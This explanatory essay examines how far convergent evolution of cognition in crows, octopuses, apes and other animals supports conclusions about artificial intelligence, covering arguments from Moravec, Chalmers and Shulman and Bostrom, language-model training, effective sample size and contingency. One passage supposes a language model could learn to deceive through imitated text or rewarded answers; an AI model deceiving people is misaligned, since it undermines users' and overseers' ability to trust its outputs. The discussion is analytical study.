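# Evolved animal brains and trained artificial networks: where inferences from one to the other break down

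## Animal convergence and the argument from it to AI

Crows, apes, dolphins, elephants and octopuses all show complex cognition, such as flexible problem-solving, planning and causal learning. Researchers identify these abilities from behaviour, not brain anatomy. Some of these animals are only very distantly related to humans. Since the 1970s, some philosophers and computer scientists have argued that if evolution reached complex cognition by more than one route, engineers should be able to reach it in artificial intelligence (AI) as well. A stronger version of the argument is that artificial systems, once intelligent enough, will come to resemble animals in their abilities and even their motives.

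Both versions depend on a distinction from evolutionary biology. Convergence is the separate evolution of a similar trait in lineages whose common ancestor lacked it. Birds and bats both have wings, but their last common ancestor had none. Homology is similarity inherited from a common ancestor. Hummingbirds fly with their wings, penguins swim with theirs and kiwis do neither, but all three inherited wings from a common ancestor. Currie uses both examples in *Comparative Thinking in Biology*. Whether a similarity counts as convergent depends partly on how one describes it, since the wings of birds and bats are convergent as wings but homologous as forelimbs.

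### The animals usually cited

The table gives one behaviour for each group and the rough age of its last common ancestor with humans. The ages for octopuses and elephants come from Shulman and Bostrom's *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). For birds, that paper gives about 300 million years, while Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* gives 320 million. All these dates are estimates and vary between studies.

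| Group | A behaviour | Last common ancestor with humans |
|---|---|---|
| Apes | Chimpanzees fish termites out of their mounds with stems | 6 to 8 million years ago (chimpanzees) |
| Cetaceans | Some bottlenose dolphins wear a sponge on the snout while they search the sea floor | Somewhat under 100 million years ago |
| Elephants | Some pass the mirror test, using their reflection to inspect a mark on their own body | About 100 million years ago |
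| Corvids | A crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without prior training, and pulled a food bucket out of a tube | 300 to 320 million years ago |
| Parrots | Alex, an African grey parrot, could count and identify objects | 300 to 320 million years ago, the same ancestor as for corvids |
| Cephalopods | Octopuses unscrew jar lids and carry shells as shields | At least 560 million years ago |

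The apes are a case of homology more than of convergence, since an ancestor that lived seven million years ago probably had much of what chimpanzees and humans now share. The octopus is a much clearer case of convergence. Shulman and Bostrom describe its last common ancestor with humans, which was also an ancestor of earthworms, as a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Nobody supposes that this creature could solve problems such as opening a jar. The rows of the table therefore do not all carry the same weight, and some are not independent cases, because a cause they share with other rows explains their outcomes.

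### How a language model is made

Language models are the artificial networks that people now most often compare with animals. A language model takes in text and predicts how it continues. Its basic element, the artificial unit, multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total. A unit with inputs x₁ to xₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ has the output f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b), where b is another adjustable number and f can simply replace negative totals with zero. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer feeds the next. Nearly all current language models use a design called the transformer, which adds a mechanism known as attention. Attention lets the computation at each point in a text draw on what came earlier. The largest models whose makers publish a weight count have a trillion weights or more. Engineers choose the network's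 layout, and training sets the weights, which start out random.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers gather trillions of words of web pages, books and computer code and split them into tokens, pieces of text about as long as a short word. At each position, the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The error at that position is −log p, where p is the probability the network assigned to the actual next token, so a confident wrong guess produces a large error. An algorithm called gradient descent then calculates, for all the weights at once, how a small change in each would alter the error, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. For a single weight w, the step is w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w, where L is the error averaged over a batch of text and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. After many such steps, the network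 can continue almost any kind of text, including text whose correct continuation requires doing a sum or following a plot.

A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions or carry out tasks. Developers therefore train it further, usually on examples of good answers and then by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, a scoring procedure rewards some of them, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make attempts like the rewarded ones more likely. The scores may come from people's preferences, from a second network that predicts those preferences, or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests.

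Developers normally fix a model's weights before deployment, and many identical copies then run at once. A user's words change the text that a copy is working on, but not its weights. Software around the model may let it run programs, search the web or keep notes in files, but a lasting change to the weights requires another round of training.

### The argument, premise by premise

In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1976) used animal evolution to argue that intelligence cannot be impossibly hard to engineer. Two major branches of the animal kingdom, vertebrates and molluscs, contain species that he counted as intelligent, and he thought the two had evolved their large brains separately. He argued that evolution and engineering face the same difficulty, because the number of possible assemblies grows exponentially with the number of components. Both cope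 by building in stages, combining subassemblies into larger units. He concluded that anything found in nature cannot be impossibly hard for people to design. He compared this to flight, since birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible before anyone built an aeroplane.

Moravec also compared computing power to engine power. He wrote that almost anything will fly with a good enough engine, and he estimated that the computers of his day were roughly a million times too slow to match a human nervous system. He expected that electronics could close that gap in ten years and that human equivalence would follow, perhaps within the next decade. His forecast was far too early, but that alone does not refute the comparison.

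In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) argued from two premises that there will be AI before long unless something such as a disaster or a deliberate ban prevents it. The first premise is that evolution produced human-level intelligence, and the second is that if evolution did so, then people can produce AI before long. He defined AI as a system at least as intelligent as an average human, with intelligence measured by behaviour alone, and "before long" as within centuries. The support for the second premise is that evolution works without foresight, so designers who have foresight ought to be faster. Chalmers also listed possible objections: evolution may have depended on processes that nobody can replicate mechanically, on a history too complex to repeat, or on an enormous amount of luck. To make these objections explicit, he proposed adding to the first premise that evolution worked "mechanically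 and nonmiraculously", so that anyone who attributes human-level intelligence mostly to luck must deny that premise.

Shulman and Bostrom pulled the reasoning further apart, into what they call the argument from problem difficulty:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes to produce.
3. If it is non-hard for evolution, then building human-level machine intelligence is not extremely difficult for engineers.
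4. If it is not extremely difficult, engineers will probably manage it before too long.
5. So engineers will build human-level machine intelligence before long.

They accept the first premise and are willing to grant the fourth. The third premise needs support from outside biology, in the form of some reason to be optimistic about engineers. But someone optimistic enough to think engineers would solve even problems that had defeated evolution doesn't need the evolutionary argument.

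The evidence from animals bears on the second premise, where "non-hard" means roughly that a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to brains like ours, so that most planets with life end up with human-level intelligence. In the rival scenario, only one such planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ does. The existence of humans cannot easily settle which is right, because in both scenarios anyone who asks the question lives on a planet where intelligence arose (an observation selection effect). Crows and octopuses are more useful evidence, because humans could have existed without them. If wormlike ancestors gave rise to complex learning, memory and tool use both within and outside the human line, then that part of the path probably did not require extraordinary luck. Each such case rules out some particular way in which intelligence might have been hard to evolve.

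Convergent evolution does not rule out every hard step on the way to human-level intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom point out that an octopus brain may run on algorithms that do not scale up, much as a chess program can beat any human at chess and be useless for anything else. All the lineages also started with neurons, which evolved only once. And we know of only one lineage that has gone from crow-level to human-level intelligence. In slides on the same problem, Shulman lists the possibilities that remain if crow-level and octopus-level intelligence evolved fairly easily: human-level intelligence may be easy too, it may be a separate hard step, or the ancestral nervous system may have been an unusually lucky one to build on.

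In a second version of the argument, engineers would rerun evolution on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that simulating a billion years of the relevant nervous systems in one year of computing would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second. The fastest computer at the time performed 10¹⁶. A more efficient search might reduce the requirement by many orders of magnitude, but they found no good basis for estimating how many, so they relied instead on the argument from problem difficulty.

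### Four conclusions

People who cite clever animals in discussions of AI may be arguing for any of four conclusions, and the later ones are much stronger claims than the earlier ones.

- **(a) Artificial intelligence is feasible.** People can build systems with complex cognition, up to and including the human level.
- **(b) Many architectures can support it.** A brain laid out like a mammal's is one way to get complex cognition among several.
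- **(c) It will have animal-like capacities.** Artificial systems will develop the abilities that animals have, in something like the same combination.
- **(d) It will have animal-like motives.** They will want the sorts of things that animals want, such as survival, resources or standing among rivals.

Moravec, Chalmers, and Shulman and Bostrom all argue for (a). Shulman and Bostrom state that their argument leaves open whether engineers will follow evolution's path or another. The case for (a) also depends less on evidence from animals than it did in 1976, because researchers can now examine working artificial systems directly.

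Conclusion (b) has good zoological support. The octopus brain forms a ring around the oesophagus. Birds lack the six-layered neocortex that anatomists once thought necessary for advanced cognition. But all these brains are made of neurons, so they show that neurons can be arranged in different ways and provide much less evidence about whether something other than neurons would suffice.

The flight comparison is a poor guide beyond that point. Aeroplanes have wings, but they do not flap, perch or want food as birds do. Someone who holds (c) can answer that brains may be more constrained than wings. Some evidence supports this. Birds and mammals seem to have evolved similar neural circuits independently, and Maria Tosches, who studies brain development at Columbia University, told Quanta Magazine that there are limited degrees of freedom for building an intelligent brain. However, she added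 "at least within vertebrates" and called the rest of the animal kingdom "a wild west". The octopus is therefore the best animal evidence for (b), but it is awkward for (c). Nothing in the arguments above bears on (d), which needs a separate premise about where motives come from.

### When an inference from convergence holds

Biologists often use convergence as evidence, but the conditions for doing so are stricter than discussions of octopus intelligence suggest. *Convergence as Evidence* (Currie 2013) analyses the basic inference, which projects a pairing of trait and environment from one lineage onto another. If several lineages in a certain environment have evolved a certain trait, one may expect the same trait in another lineage that lives in that environment.

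Cats show how the inference works and how it breaks down. They have a gap between their front and back teeth, which suits their habit of killing prey by clamping its throat. If the gap is an adaptation to this way of killing, one might predict a similar gap in any mammal that takes up large-scale predation. The prediction fails for marsupials. Currie recounts that marsupial predators evolved dog-like skulls at least four times, yet no known marsupial has evolved a cat-like one. The reason may be that marsupial molars emerge one at a time from a single point on each side of the jaw. Or it may be that a newborn marsupial has to climb to the pouch and hold on there, which takes a strong jaw very early and may leave less room for variation later. On either account, marsupial development could not have produced a cat-like skull even if the environment favoured one.

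A count of cases is not enough to support the projection, which rests on a claim that the trait was caused by a pressure that favoured it and a starting material from which it could develop. That claim can also be wrong. In *Convergence, Adaptation and Constraint*, Losos argues that convergence in similar environments often results from natural selection, but he grants that a trait can arise repeatedly in an environment for reasons other than selection on that trait there.

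An inference from animals to artificial networks is a projection of this kind onto a very odd target. *The Role of Analogy in Adaptive Explanation*, a thesis from 2010, recommends keeping to closely related lineages, so that differences in development do not spoil the comparison. That remedy is unavailable here, because a network has no ancestor in common with a crow. What can still carry the inference is the cause. If whatever produced the trait in animals is also at work on the network, and the network has the means to respond, then the animals are evidence about it. This yields a test for any proposed disanalogy, that is, any difference between animals and networks that might block a conclusion: **a difference matters only if it affects the cause that produced the trait.**

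The test requires describing traits and environments at the level of detail at which the cause operates. Hyenas and carrion beetles both eat carrion, but Currie doubts that "carrion-eater" names a single ecological role, and he warns that anyone can manufacture convergences by describing traits coarsely enough. Comparisons with networks have the same problem. A crow and a language model live in the same environment if the description is "learns from success and failure", but not if it is "finds food before winter".

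Differences in cell type are an example of a harmless disanalogy. In studies published in *Science* in February 2025, one team tracked developing brain cells in chickens, mice and geckos, and another compared an atlas of cells in the chicken forebrain with its counterparts in lizards and mice. Quanta Magazine reports that the mature circuits of birds and mammals were remarkably alike, although they had developed at different times, in different regions of the brain and from distinct types of neuron. Crows can solve problems without the mammalian cell types, and the test explains why. Natural selection acted on the behaviour that the circuits made possible, so the type of cell mattered only in so far as it changed that behaviour. By the same reasoning, a difference in material is no objection to (a) or (b) until someone names something that the original material contributes to cognition and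 the substitute cannot. Swapping one kind of neuron for another is a much smaller change than swapping neurons for artificial units, so the bird findings do not settle whether the larger change matters.

Deception in crows is weak grounds for expecting deception in language models, because the two develop under different conditions. Crows and their relatives hide food and use social deception to protect it from thieves. They depend on stores that their neighbours can rob, and presumably the birds that guarded their stores better left more offspring. A language model in pretraining has no stores, neighbours or offspring, and its weights change according to how well it predicts text. Since the cause of the crow's deception is absent, the crow is not evidence for (c) or (d) on this point, and it doesn't support the inference that an intelligent model will deceive because deception comes with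 intelligence. A model might still learn to deceive from the human text it imitates, or because deceptive answers were rewarded in reinforcement learning, but the evidence for that has to come from the text and the rewards.

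## How many independent cases there are

Apes, dolphins, elephants, crows, parrots and octopuses belong to six groups but count as fewer than six independent cases. The first three are mammals and the next two are birds, and within each of these classes the animals share a fairly recent ancestor that already had much of the relevant neural machinery. The number of independent cases depends on what each lineage inherited and on which conclusion about AI the cases have to support.

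### Gouldian repetition and true convergence

Biologists have met the same difficulty in arguments about convergence generally. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould held that evolution would take a radically different course if it ran again, and his critics answered with long lists of convergent traits. Powell and Mariscal (2015), in *Convergent evolution as natural experiment*, object that these lists mix two kinds of event, which they call Gouldian repetition and true convergence. In Gouldian repetition, natural selection acts several times on the same inherited developmental system, which could easily have been different. True convergence covers all other repeated outcomes, and only it is good evidence that a trait would appear again from a different starting point.

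On one Caribbean island after another, *Anolis* lizards have evolved similar forms, each adapted to a particular microhabitat, and several researchers have treated the islands as natural replays of evolution. The sea kept the populations apart, but they all started out as *Anolis* lizards whose bodies developed in much the same way, so the repetition may show only which forms *Anolis* lizards readily evolve. It cannot show whether some other animal would evolve the same forms, because the starting animal did not vary from island to island.

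More cases of this sort add little evidence. Ant mimicry has evolved more than 70 times in insects and spiders, but it could not have evolved in a world without ants. Powell and Mariscal think that a few convergences between very different groups are better evidence than dozens within one group, and they propose three criteria for telling strong cases from weak ones.

Specificity is how much detail the similar traits share. For example, blubber is more specific than insulation. Vague similarities recur easily, so they are less informative.

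Cases are highly independent when they owe little to developmental machinery inherited from a common ancestor. Distance on the family tree is only a rough guide, because very distantly related animals sometimes build similar traits with the same ancient genes. A more direct test is to disable a shared gene and see whether the trait changes.

A trait's scope depends on how common its necessary conditions are, and can be no wider than the rarest of them. A streamlined body needs a fluid to move through and enough internal structure to hold its shape, and those conditions are probably widespread. A flower adapted to pollination by beetles has a narrower scope because it needs beetles.

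Eyes that form images do well on all three criteria. They have evolved many times in distant groups, and the laws of optics are the same everywhere. Yet animals as different as flies and mice start building their eyes with the same gene, *Pax-6*, and the light-sensitive cells may go back to a single origin. Powell and Mariscal reply that experiments manipulating *Pax-6* have shown that it does not cause the particular features that make the eyes alike. They expect complex eyes to evolve repeatedly once light-sensitive cells exist, but leave open whether the cells themselves would evolve again. Much the same is true of complex cognition and the neurons it depends on.

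### Scoring birds, mammals and cephalopods

Powell and Mariscal did not score cognition. Applying their criteria to it gives roughly the following result.

| Criterion | Birds compared with mammals | Cephalopods compared with vertebrates |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | Fairly high: similar behaviour and similar circuits | Low: similar behaviour, very different nervous systems |
| Independence | Moderate: separately evolved circuits, but a common forebrain plan, some common cell types and some common regulatory DNA | High for the layout of the brain, but not for the neurons |
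| Scope | Uncertain outside vertebrates | Wider: two very different body plans, though both belong to mobile animals with neurons |

The scores for birds and mammals depend on a dispute, described in Quanta Magazine, that began in the 1960s. Harvey Karten, then a neuroanatomist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, mapped the brain circuits of pigeons and other birds. He found that circuits in a region called the dorsal ventricular ridge resembled those in the mammalian neocortex, and in 1969 he concluded that birds and mammals had inherited them from a common ancestor. A few decades later Luis Puelles, an anatomist at the University of Murcia, compared embryos and found that the ridge and the neocortex grow from different parts of the pallium, a forebrain region that all vertebrates have. He concluded that the two structures had evolved separately.

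The *Science* studies of February 2025 combined the two methods by following cells from the embryo to the mature brain. They found similar circuits built in a different order and from different types of neuron. Bastienne Zaremba and her colleagues at Heidelberg University also found that bird neurons from different regions of the embryo can mature into the same type, contrary to the earlier view that each region must produce its own types.

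Birds and mammals nevertheless inherited part of this machinery from their common ancestor. Inhibitory neurons, which damp the activity of other neurons, are much the same in both groups, so the differences lie mainly among the excitatory neurons, which pass activity on. In a third study, Nikolai Hecker and Niklas Kempynck used deep learning and found that mice, chickens and humans share some stretches of DNA that influence how the neocortex or the ridge develops. The specialists Quanta Magazine interviewed disagreed about whose view the results support. Maria Tosches thought that Puelles was right, Onur Güntürkün thought the results fitted Karten's ideas better, and Fernando García-Moreno, whose team did one of the studies, gave each of them half the credit. The underlying anatomy is also unsettled. *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved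 evolutionary blueprints* describes a long-standing debate over how many divisions the pallium has and which of them correspond across vertebrates.

Birds and mammals arrived at their circuits by two different developmental routes, so the circuits are not a plain case of Gouldian repetition, unlike the *Anolis* lizards, which may be one. But both routes started from a vertebrate forebrain. Powell and Mariscal make a similar point about dolphins and the extinct marine reptiles that looked like them. Their detailed resemblance has appeared only within the vertebrate body plan, so it is weak evidence about how other kinds of animal would evolve.

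Cephalopods offer a comparison from outside the vertebrates, but the resemblance is much looser. In *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, Barton and Barrett (2025) list some of the differences. Most of an octopus's neurons are in its arms, and an amputated arm keeps exploring in complex ways. The motor regions of its central brain lack the body map that mammals have. Large-brained vertebrates tend to live long and in groups, whereas cephalopods are mostly solitary and short-lived, and their brain size does not correlate with sociality across species. Because the selection pressures were apparently different, the octopus is good evidence that flexible problem-solving can occur with more than one way of life, but poor evidence that any particular way of life produces intelligence.

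No pair of lineages is both highly independent and similar in detail. Birds and mammals resemble each other in detail, but they share much of their inheritance. The comparison with the octopus is more independent but shows only a broad resemblance. This evidence is compatible with the conclusion that many architectures can support complex cognition, which requires independence and very little detail. The conclusion that artificial systems will develop animal-like capacities in something like the same combination is less well supported, because it requires a detailed resemblance that does not depend on common machinery, and neither comparison provides one.

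### What every case inherited

All the animals on the usual list have neurons, and these neurons have much in common. They signal using ion channels, proteins that let charged particles through the cell membrane. They connect at synapses, where one neuron passes a signal to another. Neuromodulators such as dopamine and serotonin adjust the activity of whole groups of neurons. The octopus and the crow both inherited these features from a common ancestor that lived more than 500 million years ago.

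Biologists are now divided on the common view that neurons evolved only once, largely because of comb jellies, gelatinous sea animals that swim by beating rows of tiny hairs. Moroz (2023), in *Syncytial nets vs. chemical signaling*, takes recent genetic comparisons to confirm that comb jellies split off from other animals first, before sponges and placozoans, which have no nervous system. If that order is right, either neurons evolved once and the sponges and placozoans lost them, or neurons evolved twice, once in comb jellies and once in the ancestors of the other animals with nerves.

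Burkhardt, Colgren and colleagues (2023), in *Syncytial nerve net in a ctenophore adds insights on the evolution*, used electron microscopy to reconstruct part of the nervous system of a young comb jelly, *Mnemiopsis leidyi*, in three dimensions. The reconstruction included five neurons from the nerve net under the skin. In most animals each neuron is a separate cell, but these five had one continuous membrane, and the team found no synapses between them. As a check, they injected one cell of a two-cell embryo with a dye that spreads through membranes. The dye later appeared in nerve-net cells throughout the body, as expected if the cells were fused.

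It is less clear how much this bears on the origin of neurons. Burkhardt and colleagues studied one species at an early stage of development, and they say the number of origins is debated. They think the similarity between comb jelly nets and the nerve nets of other animals may be superficial, but they also note that the comb jelly's neurons have voltage-gated ion channels in numbers similar to those of other animals. These channels may therefore be older than neurons. If so, even if neurons evolved twice, both origins would have started from some of the same parts.

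Moroz argues for two origins mostly on chemical grounds. The comb jellies studied so far do not appear to make acetylcholine, serotonin, dopamine, noradrenaline, adrenaline or histamine, and they use dozens of small signalling proteins, almost none of which have detectable relatives in other animals. He gives the fused net less weight, since only 5 of the 33 neurons in the reconstruction were fused and many of the others had ordinary chemical synapses. He suspects that fusion is a later specialisation and notes reports of fused neurons in several other groups, including squid, whose giant axons form by fusion.

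Later work has strengthened the evidence for fused nets but has not settled how often neurons evolved. *Revisiting nerve nets* (Jokura and Jékely, 2026) describes a second fused net in *Mnemiopsis*, made up of three neurons in its gravity-sensing organ. It also describes one of the nerve nets in *Hydra*, a small freshwater relative of jellyfish. No chemical synapses have been seen between this net's 20 neurons, and neighbouring neurons instead interlock through small protrusions. Since *Hydra* is not a comb jelly, a net without synapses is weak evidence of a separate origin, and the argument for one must depend mostly on the chemical evidence.

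This dispute has limited bearing on the argument about AI. Comb jellies are effective predators, but nobody cites them for planning or causal learning. The animals that people do cite are all bilaterians, the large group with two-sided bodies that includes vertebrates, molluscs and insects, and they inherited their neurons from the same ancestor. Moroz himself holds that acetylcholine and the monoamines, the family that includes dopamine and serotonin, arose in the bilaterians. If he is right about everything, neurons evolved twice, which would suggest that they are not so hard to evolve, but only one of the two lines has led to complex cognition.

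### What comparison cannot test

Comparing animals can show that a feature is unnecessary for cleverness if some clever animal lacks it. Some birds, for example, are clever without a six-layered neocortex. Neurons cannot be tested this way, because every clever animal has them.

The presence of neurons in every case does not show that they are necessary either. These lineages inherited neurons from a common ancestor, so they would all have them whether or not complex cognition required them. They also inherited the same genetic code, and nobody concludes from this that thinking depends on the code. Finding more clever animals would therefore not show whether neurons are necessary. To find out what a universal feature contributes, researchers can alter it and observe the effect, as geneticists did with *Pax-6*, or they can find or build a system that never had it. Artificial networks have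 no biological neurons, so tests of what they can do bear directly on whether neurons are necessary.

### A smaller number than the list suggests

Statisticians have a standard way to express how much information a set of related cases contains. The average of n independent measurements, each with variance σ², has variance σ²/n. If every pair of measurements has a correlation of r, the variance of the average rises to (σ²/n)(1 + (n − 1)r). The effective sample size is the number of independent measurements that would give the same variance:

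n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

n_eff equals the number of cases when r is 0 and falls to 1 when r is 1, because the other cases then add nothing to the first. With five cases, say apes, dolphins, elephants, crows and octopuses, and an r of 0.5, n_eff is 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) = 5/3, or about 1.7. Adding more species would raise this only slightly, to 1.8 with ten cases and 1.98 with a hundred, and n_eff can never exceed 1/r, which here is 2.

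A single value of r is too crude for real lineages, since a dolphin is much more closely related to an elephant than to an octopus. The calculation also works with a different correlation for each pair, in which case n_eff is n² divided by the sum of n and twice the total of the pairwise correlations. If the correlation is 0.8 between two mammals or two birds, 0.5 between a mammal and a bird, and 0.2 between a cephalopod and anything else, the fifteen correlations among the six groups add up to 7.2, and n_eff is 36 / (6 + 14.4), or about 1.8. One vertebrate and one octopus, with a correlation of 0.2, have an n_eff of 2/1.2, or about 1.7, so on these assumptions the other four groups add only about 0.1.

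These correlations are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones and it is not obvious how anyone could. Their values also depend on the question. If we ask whether a brain needs a particular layout, it matters little that mammals, birds and cephalopods all have neurons, and they come close to being three separate cases. If we ask whether cognition needs neurons, the correlation is 1 for every pair and the whole list is one case. So the same count of how many times intelligence evolved does not work for every conclusion about AI.

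### The lineages that did not make the list

Even if every known case of complex cognition evolved independently, the number of cases would not show how often evolution produces it, because we would also need to know how many lineages had the opportunity. Three cases would be a rate of one half if six lineages had the opportunity, but one in a thousand if three thousand did. The list of clever animals would look the same either way, because it includes only species that someone has observed doing something clever.

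Most animal lineages that might have evolved complex eyes did not, even though such eyes are one of the best examples of true convergence. Powell and Mariscal put the number of lineages with eyespots, simple patches that detect light, at about 70. The vast majority of these never evolved an eye with a distinct lens.

Powell and Mariscal do not think this damages their case, because they were asking a different question. They read Gould as claiming that many important outcomes would not appear at all in thousands of replays, and even a handful of true convergences counts against that. They add that it is hard to say what a failure is. A clam, like an octopus, is a mollusc with neurons. It could be counted as a lineage that had the materials for complex cognition and did not develop it, or left out of the denominator because an animal that filters food from the water never had much use for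 problem-solving.

A single case of evolved intelligence is enough to argue that AI is feasible, but supporting a claim about what usually happens requires also counting the cases where it didn't happen. For example, the evidence on whether capable learning systems tend to develop self-recognition or tool use includes the many animals that learn well but developed neither.

### Whether intelligence is one trait

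All of this counting assumes that the crow and the octopus evolved the same trait, which Barton and Barrett deny. They argue that comparative psychologists took concepts such as planning, executive control and working memory from the study of humans, then searched for them in other species as if they were general-purpose capacities that any brain might contain. Crows have been called "feathered apes" as a result, though no one describes apes in terms of crows. If intelligence is just a name for whatever looks human, we can't learn how many times a single trait evolved by counting intelligent species.

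Barton and Barrett's deeper objection is that cognition cannot be separated from sensing and moving. In primates, for example, the visual areas outside the primary visual cortex also take part in attention, working memory and the handling of numbers, and there is no clear line between seeing and thinking. Behavioural tests do not isolate cognition either. Human infants of a certain age fail a well-known test in which they have to search for a hidden object in its new place instead of its old one. Some of them pass if they are standing instead of sitting, or if an experimenter attaches weights to their arms, which is odd if the test measures only whether the infant has a stable idea of the object. Barton and Barrett conclude that intelligence, understood as a portable computing capacity, is not a useful concept for comparing species.

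They accept that distant species have evolved similar behaviour, and they do not object to calling it intelligent, but they reject the inference that a similar process produces it. They also note that complex, centralised brains evolved independently in chordates, cephalopods and arthropods, which are also the lineages with complex movement.

A reply can draw on *Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?* (Mikhalevich, Powell and Logan, 2017), which separates what an animal does from the mechanism that produces it. A male fruit fly starts its courtship routine when it detects the scent of a receptive female. The routine is a response to the environment, but it is rigid. The paper defines behaviour as flexible when experience can change the rules that govern it throughout the animal's life. The definition does not refer to human thought or to any type of brain, so flexibility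 in this sense can evolve more than once, and researchers can count the lineages in which it has. The paper leaves open whether planning, causal reasoning and the other abilities that psychologists regard as complex form a single natural kind.

This justifies the count only for behaviour, but that is enough for the first two conclusions about AI. The feasibility argument uses a behavioural definition of intelligence. And if similar behaviour comes from quite different processes in crows and octopuses, that supports the view that there are several ways to build a system with complex cognition. The objection weakens the third conclusion, about animal-like capacities. Expecting artificial systems to have the same combination of capacities as animals assumes that those capacities are real units that turn up together in separate lineages, and Barton and Barrett give reasons to doubt that they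 are.

Mikhalevich and colleagues propose another way to infer mechanism from behaviour. Experiments often fail to distinguish a complex explanation from a simple one. After decades of work, for example, researchers still disagree about whether chimpanzees understand what others believe or merely read their behaviour. Many psychologists choose the simpler mechanism in such cases, but Mikhalevich and colleagues argue that evolutionary evidence should decide instead, because natural selection does not generally favour simple mechanisms. That evidence would be a projection of the kind Currie analysed, with a type of cognition as the trait. But the proposal needs independent lineages in which the mechanism is already known, and the evidence from brains suggests there are at most a few.

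## Whether complex cognition was bound to evolve

The number of clever lineages does not settle how likely complex cognition was to evolve. Biologists often approach that question by asking whether anything like a crow, an octopus or a person would appear if the history of life started again from some early point. Gould expected a radically different living world, whereas the palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris expects a broadly familiar one. Their dispute matters for AI because the argument from problem difficulty depends on intelligence having been "non-hard" for evolution to produce.

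### Rerunning the history of life

In *Wonderful Life* (1989), Gould imagined rewinding the history of life and replaying it. McConwell and Currie, in *Gouldian Arguments & the Sources of Contingency*, follow the philosopher John Beatty in distinguishing two versions of this experiment. In one, something changes near the start. For example, had the meteor that killed the dinosaurs missed the Earth, mammals might not have diversified and humans would not have evolved. In the other, everything starts out the same, but the outcome still differs because every path runs through thousands of improbable stages. On Gould's view, human-level intelligence would be missing from almost every replay. Simpler kinds of complex cognition might evolve in some, but nobody could predict in which animals or in what form.

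Conway Morris thinks that the problems organisms face have few good solutions, so separate lineages keep evolving the same ones. If evolution were replayed, he thinks, the details would differ but familiar kinds of organism would still appear, including intelligent ones. In *Evolution: like any other science it is predictable*, he extends the argument to microbes. Bacteria and archaea, two separate groups of simple single-celled organisms, independently evolved a rotating tail driven by a molecular motor, and both include species that thrive in very hot or very salty water. He suggests that microbial life on other planets may therefore be more predictable than most people suppose. The subtitle of his 2003 book *Life's Solution*, *Inevitable Humans in a Lonely Universe*, reflects his view that something like humans would evolve wherever life got far enough, but that life may rarely start.

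### Twelve flasks of bacteria

Microbiologists have rerun evolution in bacteria, which nobody can do with animals. In February 1988 Richard Lenski started 12 populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* in identical flasks, with glucose as the scarce resource. According to Fox and Lenski (2015), in *From Here to Eternity*, researchers move 1% of each culture into fresh medium every day and freeze a sample of each population every 75 days, or about 500 generations. The bacteria do not exchange genes, as Lenski explains in *What is adaptation by natural selection?*, so all their variation comes from new mutations. Frozen samples can be revived, so the experimenters can rerun evolution from an earlier generation.

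The medium also contains citrate, which the original bacteria could not eat under these conditions. After 15 years, cells in one flask evolved the ability to use it. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, report that after 30 years none of the other 11 populations had done so. The cause might have been an extremely rare mutation that could have occurred in any flask at any time, or a more ordinary mutation that worked only in cells with certain earlier mutations.

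Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski tested these explanations in 2008 by reviving samples from different points in the population's history. They found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestral strain or among 9 trillion cells descended from samples of the first 15,000 generations. Later samples evolved citrate use significantly more often, so at least one preparatory mutation had probably arisen by generation 20,000.

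This result supports Gould on one point, since identical environments and selection did not lead to the same innovation. But *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion* distinguishes two meanings of "contingent". A contingent event may simply be unlikely, or it may depend on an earlier event and be fairly likely once that has happened. Citrate use was contingent in the second sense, because it became more repeatable after the preparatory mutation. The innovation then changed the conditions for everything else in the flask. Citrate users and non-users coexisted for more than 10,000 generations before the non-users died out, according to *Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause of Extinction* (Turner, Blount and Lenski, 2015).

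Some microbiologists think the long wait for citrate use in Lenski's experiment makes it look harder to evolve than it is. Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, refer to an earlier study in which their group selected directly for citrate use and quickly obtained it from two strains of *E. coli*. The group attributed the trait's rarity in Lenski's flasks to the conditions of his experiment.

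The experiment is weak evidence about brains. Citrate use is a single metabolic ability, and the bacteria evolved it without sex, in one unchanging environment, over tens of thousands of generations. Animals that reproduce sexually can combine useful mutations from different parents, and the lineages that led to crows and octopuses evolved in many environments over hundreds of millions of years. The experiment shows that an innovation can depend on earlier mutations that nobody would have noticed at the time, but it does not show how often complex cognition depends on such mutations.

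### Common minds and rare cultures

Gould and Conway Morris may each be right about different parts of cognition. In *Contingency and Convergence* (2020), the philosopher Russell Powell argues that lawlike evolutionary processes produce many humanlike cognitive capacities, which are therefore probably common in the universe. But he regards the abilities behind cumulative culture, in which each generation adds to what earlier ones learned, as entirely contingent and probably very rare. On his view, replays of evolution would often produce animals that learn and solve problems but rarely ones that do engineering. This fits the record on Earth, where several lineages have complex cognition and only one has developed science.

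A reviewer of the book objects that Powell ignores contrary evidence at several key points, and so shows at best how cognition could have evolved in a lawlike way, not that it did. The reviewer also accuses him of anthropocentrism for treating human abilities as the standard for all other animals. An interest in convergence need not be anthropocentric. Mikhalevich (2023), in *Wonderful Mind*, argues that convergence and Gould's contingency both count against the idea that evolution progresses towards humans, especially for minds. The objection about evidence is more damaging, because we would also expect several clever lineages and only one scientific species if complex cognition and science both depended on luck and science needed more of it.

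### What every observer would find

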